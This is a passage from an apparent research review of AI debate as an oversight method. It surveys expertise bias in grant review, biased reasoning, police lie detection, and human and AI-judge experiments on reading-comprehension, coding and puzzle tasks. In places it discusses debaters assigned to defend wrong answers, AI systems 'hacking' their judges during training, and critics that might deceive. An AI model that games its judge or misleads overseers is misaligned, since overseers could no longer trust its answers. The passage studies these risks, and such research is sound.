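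That margin is narrow, and the committees were large enough to limit the damage from any one reviewer's preferences. They typically had 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, all of whom voted. A person judging a debate alone has no colleagues to outvote them. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since they partly reflect how popular a field is. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li adds that scientists who expect reviewers to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications, a harm the estimate leaves out.

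Li's theoretical model shows how a large enough bias can make expertise worthless. A reviewer advises a committee that will reject an application unless it has good reason to fund it. The reviewer gains something extra whenever the committee funds work in the reviewer's own area. If this gain is small, the committee can still learn something about an application's quality from a recommendation. If it is above a certain level, the reviewer would recommend so many weak applications that the committee does best to ignore the advice and reject every application.

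*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that experts judged work in their own field more harshly. The researchers ran a competition with a US medical school for research ideas about endocrine (hormonal) diseases. The 142 evaluators were accomplished medical researchers from inside and outside that field. Each scored 15 of the 150 proposals for likely impact, on a scale from 1 to 10, without seeing the authors' names.

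The organisers assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so experts could have received worse proposals only by chance. To measure how close each evaluator was to each proposal, Boudreau and colleagues compared the medical subject headings that a librarian gave the proposal with those on the evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators gave scores about 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones, or 0.86 points lower after adjusting for each evaluator's general severity. The standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6. Scores fell steadily as closeness increased, and the evaluators' seniority and gender made no significant difference to this effect.

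Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's faults, while its merits are plain even to outsiders. They considered whether experts were marking down their rivals, but evaluators were not especially harsh on work that was both very close to their own and highly original, where rivalry should have had the most effect.

This study can't show whether the experts were more accurate, because nobody knows how good the proposals were. In the signal detection model, uniformly lower scores would count as bias. But if the faults the experts saw were real, the experts were right and the outsiders were too generous. Boudreau and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the experts were more discerning. Using only the closest experts' scores would have moved a proposal by about 32 places out of 150, on average. When they removed the quirks of individual experts from the scores,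 the experts' ranking of the best proposals moved further from the wider group's. Random error in the experts' scores can't easily explain that, but a taste shared by specialists could.

Li's reviewers favoured work close to their own, while Boudreau's gave such work lower scores, possibly because the two studies measured closeness differently. Li measured whether the reviewer had cited the applicant, and the NIH reviewers in that study knew whose application they were reading and discussed it with colleagues. Boudreau and colleagues measured overlap in subject matter and hid the names. The results suggest that knowing a subject can make an evaluator more critical, while knowing the people in it, or having a stake in its success, can make the same evaluator more lenient. An expert judge could know the subject without having those connections or that stake.

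The extra severity that Boudreau and colleagues found might not matter much in a debate, because a judge who takes a point off both sides still picks the same winner. Their finding about novelty is more worrying. The most novel proposals, measured by how many pairs of their subject headings had never appeared together in the medical literature, got markedly lower scores. If one debater defends a familiar view and the other defends an unfamiliar but true one, a judge with this leaning would favour the wrong side. Choosing a judge from a neighbouring specialty might not help, because evaluators further from the field penalised novelty about as much as those close to it. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average, in which case the lower scores would be fair.

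### What an opinion does to the reading of evidence

People without special expertise also misread evidence when they have an opinion to defend. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) demonstrated this in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, which gave the effect its name. They recruited 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not.

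Lord and colleagues gave students two studies on the death penalty. One compared murder rates before and after states introduced it, and the other compared murder rates in neighbouring states with and without it. Lord and colleagues swapped the studies' conclusions for half of the students, so neither method always favoured the same side. Students rated the study that supported their own view as more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. This tendency to accept agreeable evidence readily and look hard for faults in the rest is called biased assimilation.

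Lord and colleagues accept that some of this is reasonable, because someone with good grounds for a belief should suspect a mistake in a study that contradicts it. The error is to then treat this lopsided reading as new support for the belief. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a drug is harmful and reads two equally good studies, one on each side, that should each shift the odds by a factor of nine. The studies cancel out, so the judge should stay at 90%. A judge who gives full weight to the agreeable study but lets the other shift the odds only by a factor of three counts the original belief twice and ends up 96% sure.

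Lord and colleagues found that students on both sides said their views had become stronger after reading the same mixed evidence, a result they called attitude polarisation. Later research supports their finding of biased ratings better than their finding of polarisation. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found the biased ratings again. Their participants also said they had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after reading gave much weaker support for this. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no sign that people moved away from evidence they disliked.

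A longer debate would entrench mistaken judges if opposing evidence made them more certain. If the evidence instead moves them in the right direction but too slowly, a debate with enough good evidence could still change their minds. The later experiments fit this second possibility better, although they don't establish how much evidence a strongly convinced judge would need.

Judging a debate is more like evaluating arguments than evaluating studies, and prior beliefs strongly affect how people evaluate arguments too. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) measured how far participants agreed with eight political claims, then asked them to rate the quality of arguments about those claims. Prior beliefs affected the ratings more than argument quality did. Their research group found the same effect of belief in *Inconsistent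 Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (2024), a replication that also extended the design. Participants still rated good arguments above both inconsistent ones and appeals to authority, so quality also affected their ratings.

Research with other participants has produced similar results. In two experiments with a total of 840 UK adults, reported in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) gave participants identical arguments about immigration. Participants rated the arguments that matched their own attitudes towards immigrants as stronger. This is not quite an independent replication, because the two teams share a researcher. Replacing people with AI judges may not remove this bias, as Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that language models also confuse agreement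 with quality.

However, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, used a signal detection analysis of ratings and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They had not expected this result and suspect that it depends on the choice of statistical model. If it holds up, this could be because people with strong views on a subject tend to know more about it. That would resemble Li's finding among grant reviewers, where the same people showed both greater sensitivity and greater bias.

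None of these participants heard an opponent answer the argument they were rating. AI debate adds an opponent's reply. Experiments with opinionated judges, such as Rahman and colleagues' work on COVID-19 claims, can test whether that reply helps.

### When experience adds bias but no accuracy

Li's reviewers were biased but also better informed, whereas police officers who try to spot liars may gain only bias from their expertise. For *He's guilty* (2002), Meissner and Kassin showed 49 law enforcement investigators taped interviews with suspects and asked whether each suspect was lying. They also asked about the investigators' interrogation experience and training in detecting deception, and analysed the investigators' judgments with signal detection theory. Investigators with more training and experience were no better at telling liars from truthful suspects, but they leaned more towards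 guilt. In the model, this means a larger c with no increase in d. When liars and truth-tellers are equally common, that can only lower accuracy.

This comparison can't show that training caused the leaning, since more suspicious people may choose police work or seek out the training. An earlier experiment, *"I'm Innocent!"* (1999), gives better evidence about cause because Kassin and Fong decided which of their 40 observers received training in the signs of deception. The trained observers were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgements. Someone choosing a debate judge should therefore be wary of treating confidence or a detailed explanation as evidence of skill.

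The training may fail because much of what people believe about liars is wrong. *Beliefs, confidence and attribution bias regarding deception cues* reports that police officers and laypeople held similarly inaccurate beliefs about how liars behave, even though the officers had far more contact with suspects. Participants expected liars to show signs such as averted eyes and shifts in posture, and thought strangers would show them more often than they themselves would.

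Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that experience produces reliable intuition only if the cues in a field are regular enough to learn and people get good feedback on their judgements. A chemist whose prediction is wrong will often see the experiment fail, but a detective may never find out whether a suspect was telling the truth. Knowledge of chemistry should therefore help a judge of chemistry debates more than years of interviewing suspects help a detective spot lies. By the same reasoning, experts deserve less trust in fields where they rarely find out about their mistakes.

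In *Plausible lies and implausible truths* (2022), Elaad asked 30 police investigators and 30 laypeople to imagine being innocent suspects whose true accounts sounded unlikely. In each of four scenarios, they could tell the implausible truth, conceal something, tell a partial lie or lie outright. Investigators tended to choose plausible lies, while laypeople kept to the truth. Elaad links this to the investigators' inflated view of their ability to detect lies and tell the truth convincingly, which was associated with a preference for lying.

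The participants chose what to say, so the study doesn't measure how accurately either group judges. But it suggests that people who assess suspects for a living don't count on an honest account being believed if it sounds unlikely. An honest debater with a surprising answer faces the same problem. If judges reward plausibility, training on their verdicts would teach AI systems to make the same choice as the investigators.

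### How far grant review and police work resemble AI debate

A grant reviewer reads a single proposal, written to look as good as possible, and must find its weaknesses without help. This resembles consultancy more than debate. In a debate, the opposing AI system has an incentive to point out hidden faults, so an expert's ability to find them should matter less. The expert may still be better at judging whether a fault is serious, since both debaters will claim that the facts support them. Grant studies can't separate these two skills, because their reviewers had to use both.

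Both studies are also weak evidence about true newcomers, because every evaluator was a scientist. Boudreau and colleagues note that they did not compare experts with laypeople. The distant evaluators in their study still knew how medical research works, and could probably follow most of a proposal. The judge of an AI debate about a drug trial might not know what a control group is. That person could lose much more sensitivity than a hormone researcher does when evaluating a proposal about the liver, so the small net benefit of expertise that Li found may understate what a debate judge would gain from it.

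The reviewers' bias may, however, be a poor guide to that of a debate judge. A scientist on an NIH committee can benefit when their own field gets more funding, whereas someone hired to judge debates about many subjects usually has no stake in the answers. Such a judge could still prefer the answer that fits the theories they learned as a student. That preference is harder to remove than a financial stake, since an organisation can screen judges for financial interests but can't make them unlearn their training.

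Grant applicants can also adapt somewhat to their judges. Li notes that they usually know who most of the permanent committee members are, suggest which committee should review them and generally get their first choice, although usually only one or two committees are suitable. But an applicant sees few verdicts, months apart, and doesn't see how individual reviewers voted. An AI system in training can receive thousands of verdicts, so judge hacking is a much greater risk and might erase the narrow advantage that experts had in Li's study.

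Police interviews resemble debate in other respects, since there is a definite truth and someone may be trying to hide it. But the officer has no second, equally capable speaker to contradict a lie, and often judges by the suspect's manner. In a written debate, the judge can't see averted eyes or a change in posture, so the false beliefs about those signs can't affect the decision. The general suspicion that Meissner and Kassin measured would also have a different effect. An officer who thinks everyone is lying will wrongly accuse innocent people, but a debate judge who distrusts both AI systems equally must still choose between them.

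## Can judges who have not seen the evidence pick the right side?

Human judges who could not read a story picked the right one of two answers about it 84% to 88% of the time after hearing a debate between debaters who could read it. Earlier experiments, in which judges could also look at the story, found no benefit from debate. All of these studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Readers can usually answer the questions with unlimited time, but not after skimming for a minute. The experimenters cut each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

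### Short debates that did not help

The first of these experiments gave each side a single argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to defend assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The published collection has 2,944 arguments, enough to cover both sides of 1,472 questions.

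The judges were 194 people recruited online, who had 90 seconds per question and access to the whole story. With only the story, they were right on 63% to 70% of the questions, depending on how the experimenters had picked the wrong answer. Adding the excerpts raised this to 72% to 74%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68% to 72%. The excerpts apparently helped by pointing judges to the right passage, and arguments about what the passage meant gave no further benefit.

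In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them. Their distrust was understandable, since half the arguments were for wrong answers. Neither writer could respond to the other, so nobody exposed the misleading arguments. Parrish and colleagues thought debate might need at least one round of replies to work.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested whether reading arguments and replies helps judges. Ten new writers wrote replies to the arguments from the first study. The experimenters tried out 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, again with access to the story. Judges who read the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and excerpts. The difference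 was not statistically significant, and it stayed small when the payments were changed to discourage guessing. Judges in both groups declined to answer 7% to 8% of the time.

Poor writing probably wasn't the cause. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and replies above 7 out of 10 on average, and found that at least 85% of the replies clearly answered the other side. But the judges had five minutes, the full text and a few well-chosen excerpts to find the answer themselves, so they had little reason to rely on two strangers, one of whom was trying to mislead them.

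### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn and quote up to 250 characters of the story. The interface highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew that those words were in the text. The judge could question both sides after each round, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop. The judge lost 0.05 points for each extra round.

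The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, which covered a little over 100 questions, and in 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even someone who had read the story would score about 92.5%. Nearly all the judges started close to even odds, and the debaters showed them 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges must have learned most of what they knew about the answer from the debate.

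In one debate that the researchers used as an illustration, the question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a Cold War story, sells small arms to Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov saying that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States", and pointed out that Russia and Cuba were allies. The honest debater quoted a later scene in which the Cubans, now under arrest, complain that a Russian has framed them.

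At first the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance, partly because they had overlooked the honest debater's mention of the weapons. The honest debater then showed that Pashkov had planted the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge ended the debate 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the judge heard only from someone defending the wrong answer, and got it wrong.

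An opponent helps the judge interpret missing evidence. If a consultant offers no evidence against their own answer, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it. In a debate, the opponent would have quoted such evidence, so its absence suggests that there is none. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Under the study's scoring rule, a judge who gave even odds and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies were right about three-quarters of the time, but they would have scored better by giving even odds and stopping immediately, because confident mistakes cancelled out their gains from right answers and the small penalties for extra rounds added up.

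Michael and colleagues found no such advantage when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of those debates and 80% of the consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence per round as people did, and often repeated itself. In the consultancies, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because its false arguments were easy to spot.

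### AI debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the model. The debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Software checked each quotation against the story, and the experimenters told judges to trust only exact matches.

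The 21 human judges, chosen from 30 after a training period, made 953 judgements on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge without access to the story.

| Judge | Question and answers only | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 28-point gain for people is approximate, because the 60% comes from a separate run with 24 other questions. The 953 judgements are also weaker evidence than 953 independent ones would be, because many are about the same question. Still, debate beat consultancy in every trial where Khan and colleagues tested both with human judges. One of those trials used an earlier GPT-4 without specially selecting arguments, much as Michael and colleagues had, so a better model can't fully explain the improvement. The two studies also used different prompts, judges and questions.

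*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that a judge with no help is a weak comparison when debaters have hidden material, because it also sees less information. A few well-chosen quotations might have raised the 60% considerably without any debate. Khan and colleagues tested part of this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue.

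That agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found about excerpts. In both studies, the selection of evidence helped judges, while the prose around it either had no effect on accuracy or lowered it. Debate still affects which evidence is selected, since a lone consultant would leave out the quotations that hurt their case.

Khan and colleagues also studied the effect of making debaters more persuasive. They had a debater write up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model, without access to the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Neither step required information about which answer was right. Across 20 versions of the AI debaters, those that won more often also led the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, to the right answer more often. Selecting arguments this way helped the debater defending the right answer more than its opponent, probably because the story contained better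 evidence for that answer.

More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, so they had more room to improve at lying. They also caution that these models tended to be honest, so the favourable result for debate may not hold for a model that tries to deceive.

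Tests with human judges gave the result some support, since the judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with any of the GPT-4 versions, though the questions were different. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the ability of both AI debaters and AI judges, on tests that included QuALITY, and found results consistent with these studies.

### Why the later experiments succeeded

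Michael and colleagues name three differences that might explain why their debates helped when those of Parrish and colleagues did not. In the debates that helped, the judge could continue for as long as they wanted, could ask questions, and could not read the story.

Later results make the first two explanations less likely. Khan and colleagues found that judges who only read a finished debate were as accurate as judges who could ask questions during it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained AI debaters on the same kind of task, found that judges did equally well after one turn and after two. Verified quotations can't explain the change either, since the excerpts in the 2022 studies also came straight from the story, and judges could click on them to see the surrounding text.

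The best remaining explanation for the different results is that the later studies hid the story from judges, although no experiment changed only that. Hiding the story also changed what debate was compared with. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the text and the key excerpts. The later studies compared debate with hearing one side, or nothing at all. Both sets of results could therefore be right, because debate may help people who have no better way to learn the facts but add little for those who can look them up.

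This doesn't explain everything, because the later judges were also more accurate while seeing much less of the story. But Michael and colleagues say their figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, partly because they chose their questions differently. Their judges had also practised more. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk by one of the study's researchers, describes participants coming in for several hours a week over several months, so newcomers hired for an afternoon might not do as well.

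An opponent in a debate both argues for the other side and replies to what the first debater said. The self-play study also helps to separate the effects of these two roles by comparing debate with single consultancy and with double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other.

| Questions | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
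|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

The opponent in a debate helped these judges mainly as a second source of evidence, and only a little as a critic. On easy questions, nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. On hard questions, the debaters' replies to each other also helped, but less than adding a second consultant did.

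### What the judges got wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, about two dozen of each, and labelled the causes. A verdict could have several causes.

| Cause | Wrong verdicts in debates | Wrong verdicts in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side missed important evidence or used it badly | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument | 38% | 20% |
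| Dishonest side appealed to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Judges in consultancies typically went wrong because they never saw the decisive passage. When judges went wrong in debates, the evidence was more often available, but the honest debater didn't use it or the judge didn't take it in. A third of the mistaken verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in such cases to give the other side a chance to answer.

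None of the labels describes a judge who lacked the background knowledge to follow an argument, which is unsurprising because the stories were written for a general audience. The closest label, false intuition, describes almost the opposite problem, in which judges brought in outside ideas that didn't fit the story. For example, anyone who knows some Cold War history would expect a Russian spy to arm Cubans against the Americans, and the dishonest debater in the debate about Pashkov used that expectation. A judge who had never heard of the Cold War might have been harder to mislead on this point.

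Khan and colleagues did a similar analysis of the 161 wrong verdicts in their study and found false intuition much less often, in 5% of the mistaken debate verdicts. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67%. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, for example because it depended on the whole story. More domain knowledge wouldn't have helped much with any of these problems.

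More practice might help, but the judges who trained for months still made mistakes. According to the talk, they were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions, and the speaker saw no easy way to fix this. In the published study, judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate were right only 88% of the time. Khan's judges were more cautious. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. A developer could use such a cutoff to choose which verdicts to trust, if the judges' confidence is as informative on other subjects.

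### Missing facts and missing background

People who could read the stories without a time limit got 89% of QuALITY's hard questions right, and would probably do better on the clearer ones that Khan and colleagues selected. GPT-4-Turbo got 92.5% with the story. So the judges in these experiments lacked almost nothing except the facts of the story. They already knew what spies do, why someone might plant an invoice, and how a character's words can differ from their motives.

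By contrast, the laypeople in the earlier dispute about a blood-pressure drug couldn't resolve it even with the trial records, because they wouldn't know what the rise in liver enzymes meant.

The talk describes GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that creates this second kind of gap. One question asks how many distinct forms the product of a chemical reaction can take. A chemist from the right subfield can answer it, but a physicist will usually fail, even after searching the web for more than half an hour. Khan and colleagues tried some debates on GPQA, but the AI debaters of the time didn't know enough to argue persuasively. They also saw no improvement when a weaker judge faced stronger debaters on general-knowledge and academic questions with no hidden text. Later researchers took this kind of experiment further.

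The QuALITY results support using judges who haven't seen the evidence, but they only weakly support using judges who don't know the subject. They are even weaker evidence that ignorance is an advantage, because none of these studies compared judges with different amounts of background knowledge. Every judge was also close to impartial, since nobody had a stake in an old science-fiction story and hardly anyone arrived with an opinion about it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test debate on people with strong existing views.

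The judges were uninformed about the story, but they were probably better than average at weighing arguments. Most of Michael's participants were competitive debaters, and Khan and colleagues kept only the judges who agreed well with others and explained their decisions clearly. All of Michael's participants also knew how the question writers worked, which helped them guess what an ambiguous question meant.

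Verified quotations also helped the judges. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge could not find out. Kenton and colleagues (2024) warn that using quotations and letting only the debaters read the text limits how fully such experiments can test the benefits that theory predicts for debate. Carro and colleagues, who tested debate without a hidden text, repeat this warning.

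Even a verified quotation shows only that certain words appear in the text. One question in the two-turn study asked about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human captives. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them to bounty hunters in the same condition. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer claimed that bounty hunters typically behave this way, and the other replied that the story never mentions any. No quotation can prove that absence, so a judge who can't read the story has to reason that the first writer would have quoted a mention of bounty hunters if there had been one.

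Some real disputes have a text that both sides accept, such as a contract or a company's emails. A judge could rely on quotations from it, much as these judges did, if their meaning was plain. In the drug dispute, a verified quotation from the trial records could establish that enzymes rose to three times the normal level, but not that the rise was harmless. The debaters could quote medical journals on that point, but the judge would then need some idea of which journals and studies to trust. Khan and colleagues leave open how well debate would work when the evidence is spread across many scientific papers.

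A longer debate also helps a judge who lacks facts more than one who lacks background knowledge. The talk notes that in a long enough QuALITY debate, the debaters would eventually quote the entire story, and the judge could read it and ignore the arguments. Two chemists could likewise quote an entire textbook to a newcomer, but the newcomer would have to learn chemistry before the quotations were of much use.

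## Does giving the judge more knowledge always help?

In most experiments, judges that know more or reason better give more accurate verdicts. Debate improves their accuracy less, because they make fewer mistakes without it. In one experiment, however, judges that could check a few facts did worse than judges that could check none.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared four AI judges on nine sets of questions. The weakest was Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, and the strongest was Gemini Pro 1.5, which also served as the debaters. All four are far behind current models, so the pattern of the results matters more than the scores.

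In three question sets, the judge could not see the article, as in the QuALITY experiments. On these, every judge except Gemma was more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when guessing without the article. But all four judges were most accurate when they read the article and answered directly.

In five other question sets, judges could see everything the debaters could. These sets covered college-level exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, popular misconceptions and graduate-level science (GPQA). Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but most would have done as well or better by answering directly.

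| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with a direct answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

The ninth set combined text with images that the judge could see, and there too debate made no significant difference.

Debate probably helps less when the judge already has the relevant facts, because it can no longer supply missing ones. It can still expose faulty reasoning, but a judge skilled enough to recognise the fault can often answer the question alone. Debate can also mislead the judge, since half of what the judge reads argues for the wrong answer. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, and one of them was arguing for the wrong answer.

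Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, none of which involved hidden material. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about popular misconceptions. In half of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Only one of the 24 debates required outside information that the judge couldn't get, so more facts would have prevented few of these mistakes.

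Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding didn't help either, and often made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect weak judges trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspect the judges were unused to the task, because developers train models mostly to answer questions directly.

Debate has an advantage that average accuracy doesn't show. In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the answer the AI system had chosen to defend, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against that answer, judges rejected many more wrong answers, but also more right ones. A developer who uses the verdicts as training rewards might accept that tradeoff.

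### When the critic checks answers better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why debate helps some judges and not others, again with nothing hidden from the judge. A model called the proposer writes a solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Because the critic may agree, neither copy has to defend an answer it thinks is false.

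The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A solution to a programming problem is correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The solution counts only if every cell is right.

The table gives the percentage of solutions that each judge classified correctly, calculated from the paper's error rates. The first column of figures shows how often the critic's own opinion of the solution was right.

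| Debaters / judge | Critic | Judge sees solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 90.9 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 78.1 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 89.4 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 83.1 |
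| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 77.6 |

In the first three pairings, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than a judge who saw only the solution, and debate raised the judge's accuracy to about the critic's level. Debate made almost no difference in the gpt-oss pairing, where the critic was less accurate than the judge, or in the last pairing, where the critic was barely more accurate.

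Whether debate helped depended on how much better the critic was than the judge at checking a solution, which is a different skill from producing one. Gemini 3 Flash could solve few of the puzzles itself, yet after a debate it classified 91.7% of the solutions correctly. A general gap in ability doesn't explain why debate helped Qwen3.5-122B's judge but not the larger gpt-oss model's, because the two gaps were almost the same size. Working alone, Qwen solved 73.7% of the programming problems and its judge 65.2%, while the gpt-oss model solved 67.7% and its judge 59.0%.

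Elasky and colleagues report their main results as macro-F1, a score that penalises judges who approve everything. For correct solutions, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, FP the number of wrong ones it approves, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. The same formula, with the roles swapped, gives a score for wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.43.

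By this measure, debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 15.7 and 14.0 points in the first three pairings. The differences in the other two, 1.4 and −0.2, could easily be due to chance. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about this research, a reader objected that two judges can get different F1 scores even if both guess at random. Accuracy doesn't have that problem and shows the same pattern, with debate ahead by 7 to 11 points in the first three pairings and by about one point in the others.

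A better critic is useful only if the judge checks what it says. Elasky and colleagues had an AI model review a selection of verdicts and label whether the judge had checked the solution itself. The three judges that benefited had done so in at least 78% of their correct verdicts, whatever the procedure. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate. With a critic present, it tended to summarise the two sides instead. No person verified the labels, but a difference that large is unlikely to come from labelling errors alone.

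On one programming problem, a critic helped the Qwen judge catch an error it had missed on its own. The task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) of n points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total of at least n. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge then tried a tree of three points, whose branch sizes add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and saw that the program would wrongly accept a smaller total.

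The gpt-oss judge failed to use a similar hint. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named zero as the input that would expose the bug. The judge drew up a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero and printing 1, and it approved the program with 99% confidence. The judge could see the code, so it had all the facts it needed.

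On the programming problems, a second advocate didn't help the judges the way a critic did. Elasky and colleagues tried two consultants, each defending its own solution. This made no significant difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered the Qwen3-4B judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. A second consultant did help in the self-play experiments on QuALITY, probably because each could quote text the judge hadn't seen. A judge that can already see the problem and the solution needs someone to test the solution rather than another consultant to defend one.

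Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Their critic also had no reason to mislead. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the procedure as non-adversarial, and a reader called it closer to a grading aid than a debate. The results therefore show what a judge gains from a better-informed critic that is trying to be right, but a critic trained to win might use its extra knowledge to deceive.

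### How large should the gap be?

Elasky and colleagues also tested the effect of a more capable judge. They kept the arguments from the programming debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model.

| What the judge saw | Macro-F1, 35B judge | Macro-F1, 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
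| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The better judge scored much higher on consultancies, which have no critic, but no higher on debates, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Part of the original advantage came from instructions telling the judge to be sceptical of the proposer. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the 35B judge did better on consultancies, and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Debate scores hardly changed under any combination of judge and instructions, so a good critic made up for most of what the smaller judge lacked.

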